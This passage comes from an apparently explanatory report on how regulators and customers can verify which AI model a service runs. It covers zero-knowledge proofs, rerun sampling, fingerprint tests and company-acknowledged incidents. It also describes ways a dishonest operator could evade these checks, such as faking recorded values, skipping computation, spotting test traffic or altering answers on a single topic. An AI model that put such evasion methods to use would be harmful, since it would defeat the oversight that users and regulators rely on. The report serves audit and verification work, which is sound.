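|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama 2, 13 billion weights | 2,048 | 803 seconds | Yes |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion weights | 24 requests of 1,024 | 223 seconds | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion weights | 4,096 | 92.5 seconds | No |

Adjusted for model size and text length, both 2026 runs are more than 40 times as fast as zkLLM's. Newer chips account for part of the gain. The adjustment counts only the weights a model uses for each token, about 16 billion of Maverick's 400 billion.

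Anthropic developed FlashProve with researchers at EPFL in Switzerland, MIT and the company StarkWare. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as protection against a routing service that secretly swaps in another model, or an attacker who tampers with the replies. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* that only one earlier system had proved output from Maverick, and that it needed 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second, or 1,000 in about nine seconds, but only when it proves many requests together. For a single request, Razzaq (2026) gives a speed of 17 tokens a second in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

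Checking a proof is much easier than making one. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that the operator takes about 39 minutes to make a commitment, which covers roughly 16 million requests. A user downloads the 6.5 MB commitment once and a proof of about 19 MB for each request. Each proof takes about 20 seconds to check on an ordinary processor.

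Producing a proof takes the operator 72 to 94 times as much GPU time as running the model normally. No company could afford that for every reply, but a regulator might not need proof of every reply. If the regulator asked for proofs of one reply in a thousand, chosen after the model had replied, the operator would use 7% to 9% more GPU time.

A valid FlashProve proof also covers less than a user might assume. Solberg writes that by default each proof checks one token, the model's top choice for the next word fragment after a given text. An optional setting checks every token of a reply against a looser standard. Most chatbots choose randomly between likely words, and FlashProve doesn't check that choice. If the operator cuts a reply short, the proof is still valid for the shorter reply. Requests can't exceed 1,024 tokens, or a page or two of text.

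Outsiders need a way to check Anthropic's proof system, because Anthropic could be the company under suspicion. It has published the code and two separate checking programs. One is written in Lean, a language for machine-checked mathematics, and comes with a proof that it accepts only what the protocol's security guarantee covers. But Pogorelec notes that the paper, the Lean protocol and the working code are three versions of the system, and that Anthropic's team doesn't promise they match. The program that makes the proofs has no machine-checked guarantee. An error in it could leak information about the weights, but shouldn't help an operator pass off a false reply, because the checking program would reject it.

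Sable proves more about each reply. Its proof covers every token, the random choices and the rule for when to stop. Sable has handled texts of up to 16,384 tokens. Proving takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the same model, and Solberg estimates that a proof for 4,096 tokens costs 6.4 cents. One processor core can check that proof in 19 seconds.

Sable isn't zero-knowledge, though, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 proofs would reveal a closed model's weights. It therefore suits open-weight models, but a regulator could download and rerun such a model more cheaply. The proof is more useful to a customer who has no GPU and wants to check a hosting company.

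### A stand-in for the real model

FlashProve and Sable both produce proofs about a modified version of the model. GPUs normally calculate with rounded decimals, but these proofs need whole numbers and exact rules. Each system therefore converts the model into a version that uses only whole numbers, and its output doesn't always match the original's. Solberg found that Sable's version of Qwen2.5 chose the same top word as the original at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's version differed from the original at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

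The whole-number version of a model can choose different words from the original, but Sable's versions of two newer Qwen models scored within two percentage points of the originals on two standard tests of knowledge and arithmetic. The regulator would have to audit the whole-number version in March, and the operator would have to serve that same version, because some honest replies from the original would fail the proof.

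In *FlashProve-Next* (2026), Song, an independent researcher, tries to avoid this by proving replies from the model exactly as a company serves it. The operator records its calculations while the model answers, then proves a random sample of them to within a small rounding error. The commitment also covers hidden system prompts and the rules for choosing words, which a commitment to the weights alone would miss.

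In return, the guarantee is weaker, because under the default settings an operator could skip just under half of the computation on every reply and still pass. Song chose these settings to catch cheats that change most of the work, such as sending a request to a cheaper model. Lowering the limit to a tenth of the computation would take nearly seven times as many samples and increase the extra computing by about the same factor. The tests so far are also small. A proof for a model with 0.6 billion weights took 450 seconds of GPU time. Song has not yet completed the argument that this version of the system hides the weights.

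Other researchers have made the proofs smaller or quicker to produce. *NanoZK* (2026) proves each part of a model separately, using about 3.5 kilobytes per part, but its tests used models no more than 768 numbers wide, while modern ones are more than 4,000 wide. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that its method makes a proof for a model of 7 billion weights in a few milliseconds, compared with 388 seconds for zkLLM. The method reveals the numbers along one path through the model, including the weights on that path. Each check therefore covers little of the computation and exposes some of what a closed model's owner wants to hide.

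### Rerunning a sample of requests

A verifier that holds the weights can use much less computation by rerunning a random sample of logged requests and comparing the results. An escrow agent could do this with its reference copy if it also had the users' questions and the settings.

Tying an audit to a running model is difficult because computers can get different numbers from the same calculation even when nobody has tampered with them. Suppose a computer keeps only two digits and has to add 10, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 10, it gets 10.4, rounds that to 10, adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 10 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 10.8 and rounds to 11. GPUs keep more digits but still round, and their order of addition depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests arrive at the same moment.

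When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and that may change everything after it. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which the same request, sent 1,000 times to the same model with the same software and random word choice switched off, produced 80 different replies.

The verifier can prevent a single difference from spreading by feeding the finished reply through the model in one pass and checking, at each position, what the model would have produced given the preceding words the operator sent. This is also faster than generating a new reply. The verifier still has to decide how much difference to allow.

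*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks a model's reply by comparing numbers from inside the model. As the model answers, the operator records the 128 largest values in its last internal layer, along with their positions, and sends them to the verifier in compressed form. The verifier recalculates the values and accepts the reply if the differences stay below fixed limits. *TOPLOC* reports 100% accuracy in detecting a different model, an altered prompt or a change in numerical precision, with no false alarms across several types of GPU.

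Karvonen and colleagues wrote that TOPLOC's single limit for all models misses small changes such as quantization. The problem seems to be the limit more than the recorded values, because when the team trained a separate detector for each case, the detectors identified four-bit quantization from those values after only a few tokens.

A more basic weakness is that the recorded values don't show where the reply came from. An operator could get a reply from somewhere else, run it through the approved model afterwards and send values that match perfectly. This would save no computing, because the operator would still have to run the approved model, but a regulator that suspects manipulation rather than cost-cutting would want to rule it out.

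### Using the random seed as evidence

*DiFR* closes much of that gap by checking how the model chose each word. A chatbot usually adds random noise to the score of every candidate word and picks the word with the highest total. The noise is generated from a number called a seed. If the operator and the verifier use the same seed, they get the same noise and should nearly always pick the same word.

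Suppose the verifier calculates totals of 8.1 for "yes", 7.9 for "no" and 3.0 for "maybe". If the operator's reply contains "yes", the difference from the highest total is 0. If it contains "no", the difference is 0.2, which rounding could explain. If it contains "maybe", the difference is 5.1, which rounding is very unlikely to explain. The verifier averages these differences over many tokens and compares the average with a threshold.

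To set the threshold, Karvonen and colleagues ran three models with up to 30 billion weights on different GPUs and in different honest setups, and measured how much the results differed. They then deliberately altered some runs and tested whether the method could tell them from honest ones while wrongly flagging 1% of honest batches. For four-bit quantization, 300 tokens were enough to tell them apart almost perfectly. Subtler changes, such as storing the model's working memory with less precision, took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens.

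The method had trouble detecting the smallest changes. For the largest of the three models, the average score couldn't reliably distinguish a slight increase in randomness from the normal variation between two types of GPU. It could when the verifier used the same equipment as the operator. Allowing more types of hardware therefore makes it easier for a dishonest operator to hide small changes.

At a 1% false alarm rate, a regulator that checks 1,000 honest batches should expect about ten false alarms. A single failed check therefore does not justify an accusation, but it is a reason to take a larger sample.

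Random sampling can also catch an operator that cheats only some of the time. If the operator swaps the model for 1% of requests, a random sample of 300 requests has a 95% chance of including at least one that was swapped. Each reply has to be long enough for the test to work, and the log has to be complete, because the verifier can't sample a request that the operator left out.

Some later work tries to remove the tolerance. Developers can write software that adds numbers in a fixed order, so the same type of machine always gives the same result and the verifier can demand an exact match. A 2025 version from the company Thinking Machines Lab did about 20% less work in the same time. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that AI software already gives repeatable results under fixed conditions, and that the code for DeepSeek's V4 model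 does so even when the number of simultaneous requests changes. The verifier would still need to match the operator's setup closely.

Rerunning adds almost no work for the operator, and the verifier has to recompute only the sample. But Song points out that customers of a closed model never have the weights, the full prompt and the seed. Someone else would have to do the checking, and the customers would have to trust that party's report.

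### Proposals for checks between rival states

Two studies from July 2025 propose designs for verifying AI agreements between rival governments, but neither tests a working system. A government can't order a rival to hand over its logs, as a regulator can with a company, and it may not trust the rival's hardware, software or staff.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Baker and colleagues, combines six layers of checks on large-scale AI development and use. In one layer, the AI chips themselves would sign certificates describing the work they had done. Others use separate equipment, such as devices that record traffic between chips so that inspectors can rerun part of the work, and sensors that help estimate how much computing a site is doing. The rest rely on people and include whistleblower programmes.

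With several layers of checks, a state has to defeat all of them to cheat unnoticed. Three independent checks that each miss 30% of violations would together miss less than 3%. Real checks may be less independent, because the state under inspection controls the building, the electricity and the staff.

NVIDIA's GPUs can already attest to their software, and *DiFR* shows that rerunning works on fairly small models. But Baker and colleagues say that many of the needed technologies have yet to be built or tested against a determined opponent. Their research agenda includes repeating a model's output exactly, storing sensitive records safely for later inspection, and confirming that a data centre's other work isn't disguised AI work.

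*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), a report from the University of Oxford, examines several possible agreements and how states could verify each. It makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics so that its conclusions don't depend on everything going well.

Neither study could take FlashProve into account. Anthropic suggests that regulators could use such proofs to confirm that chips are serving approved models, which would help if an agreement limited the training of new ones. Song writes of *FlashProve-Next* that the proof shows that the operator has a valid record of the computation, but not which chips did the work. A state could therefore prove that every reply came from an approved model while other chips in the same building trained a new one.

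## Testing a service from the outside

Cryptographic proofs and reruns need the operator's cooperation, but anyone can send the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of the declared model and compare the answers. Since 2024, researchers have developed statistical tests based on this idea, which often cost less than a dollar to run, and have tried them on dozens of commercial services.

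### Comparing two sets of answers

A chatbot can answer the same question differently each time, so one different answer is weak evidence that the service runs a different model. The regulator has to compare how often each answer appears. Suppose it asks its reference copy ten times to choose between 3 and 7, and gets nine 7s and one 3. It then asks the service ten times and gets three 7s and seven 3s, which is six fewer 7s.

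To see how often chance would produce a gap that large, the regulator pools all 20 answers and randomly splits them into two groups of ten. If it does this 1,000 times, about 20 of the splits have a gap of six or more, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applied this method to longer replies. The test counts the positions at which two replies have the same text. If replies from the same source resemble each other more than replies from different sources do, the two models probably differ. In trials with known alterations, such as reduced numerical precision or a hidden watermark, the test detected the typical alteration 77% of the time, using ten replies to each of 25 prompts. The mildest reduction in precision was much harder to detect.

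In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues compared 31 services from nine companies that offered Meta's open-weight Llama models with reference copies they ran themselves. Eleven of the services gave measurably different answers from the reference, and each audit cost less than $1. One company's version of a small Llama model differed from the original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Only two of the nine companies had disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang, a co-author, co-founded one of the nine, Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper declares this connection and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

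Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested how well such methods detect a provider that secretly cuts costs. Most did badly. Programs trained to distinguish a model's normal output from its reduced-precision output did no better than guessing. Standard benchmarks also helped little, because a large Llama model scored 78.2% on a test of general knowledge and its reduced-precision version scored 77.8%. When a fifth of the replies came from a reduced-precision version, the equality test did no better than chance.

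The strongest signal available from software was the probability that a model assigns to each possible next word. Suppose the reference copy gives "blue" a probability of 62% and the service reports 48%. The regulator can see the gap from one request. If the service returned only words, the regulator's estimate of the probability would still typically be off by about five percentage points after 100 requests.

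Even these probabilities vary slightly between chips and software versions, so Cai and colleagues did not consider them accurate enough on their own. The auditor also needs the model's weights to calculate the expected probabilities, and the provider has to reveal the probabilities its service produces. In March 2025, OpenAI and DeepSeek revealed them for the 20 most likely words, while Anthropic and Amazon's Bedrock revealed none. The team concluded that no software test was reliable against a determined provider and saw more promise in protected hardware.

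### Reaching another model and recognising it

Providers can save money by sending some requests to a cheaper model than the one they declare. If a service does this with a randomly chosen 15% of requests, a regulator who sends 20 independent requests has about a 96% chance (1 − 0.85^20) of reaching the cheaper model at least once.

The regulator may not recognise the cheaper model even when its requests reach it. About three of its 20 requests would be answered by the cheaper model, and those replies might look normal. If a quarter of the cheaper model's replies are noticeably odd, the regulator has a 53% chance of getting at least one odd reply from it in 20 requests. The declared model gives odd replies too. If 2% of its replies are odd, an honest service that uses only the declared model has a 33% chance of producing at least one in 20 requests.

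A larger sample separates the two cases better. In 200 requests, the honest service should give about 4 odd replies and the mixed service about 11. The regulator could set its limit at 7 or 8 and would usually judge both services correctly.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test that relies on a count like this. It needs the declared model's weights, so it suits open-weight models, and it has four steps:

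1. The auditor sends the service 200 ordinary prompts and collects one reply to each.
2. The auditor runs the declared model over each reply to calculate how improbable its words are.
3. The auditor adjusts the assumed temperature, the setting that controls randomness, once for the whole batch.
4. The auditor counts the replies that are still far too improbable and compares the total with a limit.

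The third step deals with honest differences between providers. One provider may run a model with more randomness than another, or discourage it from repeating itself. Such settings shift all the replies together, whereas a substitute model makes only some of them stand out. To set the limit on odd replies, the team ran the declared model in 16 to 19 legitimate setups and measured how many each produced. The limits ranged from five to eight odd replies in 200.

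An audit cost less than $0.16 in service charges and took two to eight minutes on a GPU. Mei and colleagues tried it on 26 services that appeared to run the declared model normally, and the highest false alarm rate was 6.9%. When they mixed in replies from other models to make up 10% of the sample, the test caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings.

The hardest substitute to catch was the previous release of the same model. When long replies from one deployment of Qwen3.6-27B were mixed in with those of Qwen3.8-27B, the test caught the substitution at most 7% of the time, even when the older model's replies made up a quarter of the sample. This is a serious gap for a regulator, because an unapproved update may well be closely related to the approved model.

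### Random numbers, obscure facts and tool choices

Other tests published in 2026 require only a trusted service for comparison, not the model's weights. The tester asks both services questions that different models tend to answer differently.

In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for one-word answers to requests such as "name a random number between 1 and 100". Language models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. Qwen3-Max answered 42 in all 30 tries, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. Bruckner used ten such tasks in four languages and treated each model's pattern of answers as its fingerprint. Collecting all 326,047 replies cost $34.44, or about $0.21 per model.

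With all 40 combinations of task and language, the test had an equal error rate of 7.3%, meaning that at the threshold where the two error rates are equal, it rejects 7.3% of genuine models and accepts 7.3% of impostors. With eight combinations, or about 120 requests, the rate was 10.6%. These figures come from comparing two halves of the same model's replies. The test was noticeably less accurate when the reference came from a different provider. Bruckner had to leave out models that always reason before answering, including some leading ones.

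*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests a service with questions near the limit of a model's knowledge. For example, one model consistently gives the same boiling point for hexamethyldisilazane, while others often give different ones. The auditor checks only whether the service gives the same answer as that model, so the answer can be wrong. Easier questions, such as the boiling point of water, don't distinguish between models because every good model answers them correctly. If a question is too obscure, the same model's answer may vary each time.

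The auditor first asks the reference model every question again to measure how often its answers change. Suppose the auditor has 200 questions and concludes that the reference changes its answer at most 8% of the time. A faithful service's answers should differ from the stored ones about 16 times or fewer. The chance that a faithful service would differ 30 or more times is less than one in a thousand.

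Fang and colleagues tried this on 16 commercial models. The test detected all 155 substitutions in which the replacement was cheaper or in the same price class. It raised no false alarms in 16 checks of a model against itself, or in a later round of 28 such checks. One audit of GPT-6 Astra cost about $0.67, not counting the cost of preparing the questions.

The test was less reliable when the replacement was better than the declared model, missing 13 of 85 such substitutions. A stronger model can answer many of the questions that a weaker one can barely answer. Fang and colleagues left these cases out of their main results because a provider has little financial reason to give customers a more expensive model. A regulator would still want to catch them, since a more capable model could be dangerous in ways the approved one is not.

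Partial substitution was harder to detect here too. In simulations with two rounds of questions, the other model had to handle between 15% and 55% of requests, depending on which model it was, before the test caught the substitution 95% of the time.

*AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a model's actions instead of its words. Many AI services now act as agents, which use software tools for tasks such as sending an email or booking a meeting. The auditor offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three ways to create a calendar entry, and records which one it picks. The test repeats each of 20 such situations 50 times, so an audit takes 1,000 requests and costs less than $1. In a set of 36 models, it told apart all 630 pairs and never reported a difference when comparing a model with itself.

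Another advantage of tool choices is that hidden instructions seldom change them. Wang and colleagues gave five models three different system prompts without altering their weights. Their test wrongly reported a different model in one of the 15 cases, while an older test, Model Equality Testing, did so in ten. For three of the five models, a system prompt of a single space was enough to make the older test commit this error.

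### Why a failed test does not prove fraud

Some of the highest failure rates come from "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that offer models in places where the developers do not sell them. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2026) found 17 such resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. The team checked eight models at each of three resellers. In 11 of the 24 cases (45.83%), the fingerprint matched a different model from the one on offer. Two resellers' versions of GPT-5, for example, looked more like a small open-weight model from the GLM family.

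Zhang and colleagues also ran their fingerprint test on services they had set up themselves, so they knew the right answers. The test wrongly flagged 3% of honest services and missed 5% of substitutions. Those are good results, but the chance that a flag is correct also depends on how common cheating is. If a regulator checks 1,000 services and ten are cheating, it should catch nine or ten of them but also flag about 30 of the 990 honest services, so about three quarters of its flags would be false. A flag is much more likely to be correct among shadow resellers, where nearly half the services failed the test.

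A difference that is not due to chance may still have an innocent explanation. The provider may have installed an update, changed the numerical precision, added a system prompt or used different software. Bruckner compared 34 pairs of services that offered the same model through different providers. In ten pairs, the two services differed more than the most similar pairs of different models did. One of the ten was GPT-4 from OpenAI and GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure, where fraud seems unlikely.

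Fang and colleagues found that seven of 28 services on six reselling platforms were inconsistent with their references. Six of the seven were sold as Claude models. Two results were close to the threshold, but at one platform the model sold as Claude Opus 4.6 differed from the stored answers 48% of the time, compared with 4% for the real one. Some platforms sold the same Claude models at two prices, and the cheaper version failed more often, which looks suspicious, though the team did not claim to know the cause.

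Hidden instructions can be easier to identify, because AI services usually bill by the token and report how many they processed. If the auditor sent 40 tokens and the service reports 65, something added 25. Wang and colleagues used this check on nine services and found signs of hidden prompts at five. The evidence is weak for three of the five, which had only about one extra token, since a small difference in formatting could explain it. The largest surplus was 25 tokens.

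Model Equality Testing flagged all five of these services, while the test based on tool choices flagged only the one with 25 extra tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that Model Equality Testing was reacting to the prompts rather than to a different model. They could not confirm this, because the providers do not disclose what they run.

A test can be too strict or too forgiving. When Fang and colleagues varied the prompts and settings of honest services, Model Equality Testing wrongly flagged the services in 29 of 30 trials. After Mei and colleagues recalibrated the same test to tolerate such variation, it missed every 10% substitution they tried. Both teams were promoting rival tests, but their results suggest that a test that allows more honest variation also misses more cheating.

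"Honest variation" may include changes a regulator wants to check for, such as a new system prompt. The regulator could run two tests, one that is sensitive to the prompt and one that mostly is not. If a service fails only the first, a changed prompt or setting is a likely cause. If it fails both, the regulator has more reason to suspect that the weights have changed.

A service can also pass a fingerprint test and still perform much worse than the original. All three resellers that Zhang and colleagues examined passed the test for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but their versions answered only about 37% of questions from a medical exam correctly, compared with 84% for Google's own service. The test may have identified the right model while something else about the service was badly wrong.

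### Who holds the reference copy

All these tests need a trustworthy reference to compare the service with. For an open-weight model, the tester can use the published weights, but for a closed model the only available reference is usually the developer's own service. This works if the suspect is a reseller, and both Zhang and colleagues and Fang and colleagues used this approach in their field audits. If the suspect is the developer, the regulator would be comparing the developer's service with itself.

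An escrowed copy would solve this. Without one, the regulator can record the service's answers during the March audit and repeat the questions in June, as Gao and colleagues suggest. The regulator could then learn whether the service had changed without holding the weights. It would still have to trust that the service was running the audited model in March, and it could not tell from the answers alone whether it had permitted a change.

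The record also covers only the questions the regulator asked. Suppose someone alters a chatbot's answers about one election, and one question in 10,000 is about that election. A random sample of 1,000 questions has only about a 10% chance of including any of those questions. The regulator can ask about elections directly, but only if it suspects that those answers have been altered.

Changes to the weights may be easier to notice than this suggests, because they tend to have side effects. Gao and colleagues gave a Llama model a small amount of extra training on code, and their test could detect the change from how the model continued Wikipedia articles. A filter or a line in the system prompt may not have such side effects.

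A service might also recognise test traffic and treat it differently from ordinary requests. Bruckner replies that this would do little to help a dishonest provider if the auditor keeps changing its questions. The provider would have to reproduce the declared model's behaviour on arbitrary everyday prompts, which is "tantamount to running" that model, so it would save little or nothing by cheating.

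This is a good argument when the provider wants to cut costs, because such a provider gains only by using a cheaper model for much of its traffic. It is weaker when the provider wants to manipulate people. A provider that wants to influence what people read about one election can run the approved model for everything else, and its answers would then match the reference on almost any question the auditor happened to ask.

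A passing result also applies only to the period of the test, as Zhang and colleagues warn, but an audit costs so little that a regulator could repeat it every day.

### Differences that companies have acknowledged

Companies have sometimes admitted that people were using a different model from the one the company had described or intended. Ordinary users and close readers exposed several of these cases without using any of the tests above.

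In April 2025, Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised its high score on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbots and vote for the better reply. Meta said in its announcement that the score belonged to an "experimental chat version", so the model evaluated was not the one people could download. Outside researchers noticed the wording and saw that the two versions wrote very differently. LMArena said Meta should have made the difference clearer, then added the public version, which ranked far lower.

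In May 2025, X users noticed that xAI's chatbot Grok kept bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI said the next day that someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's system prompt, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. Comparing the model's weights would not have revealed this change, because the system prompt is separate from the weights. xAI promised to publish its system prompts and add checks on changes to them.

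Anthropic's case in the summer of 2025 took longer to establish. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces weeks of poor answers from Claude to three infrastructure bugs. Users began reporting problems in early August, but their reports were hard to tell apart from the usual complaints. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when the reports became more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests had gone to the wrong servers, and some replies contained odd characters or broken code. The company's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), records the problem as resolved on 17 September.

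The bugs were intermittent, so an outside test might have missed them if its requests had gone to unaffected servers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) describes the added difficulty of running Claude on three kinds of hardware. Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. Outsiders can't confirm this from the replies alone, because a bug and a deliberate cut in quality could look the same.

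In a similar case, *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 14 April 2026) reported widespread complaints about Claude's performance. Later that month, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributed the problems to three changes in products built around the model, including its coding assistant, Claude Code. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) explains that each change affected different users at different times, so people described very different symptoms.

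One of the changes was supposed to clear Claude's earlier reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that a bug cleared it again at every later turn, which made Claude seem forgetful and repetitive. The models were not at fault, and the company says its API, which developers use to connect directly, was unaffected. A regulator that tested Claude through the API during those weeks could have found a perfect match while people using Claude Code were getting worse answers. To catch the problem, it would have had to test Claude Code itself, in sessions with a break of more than an hour.
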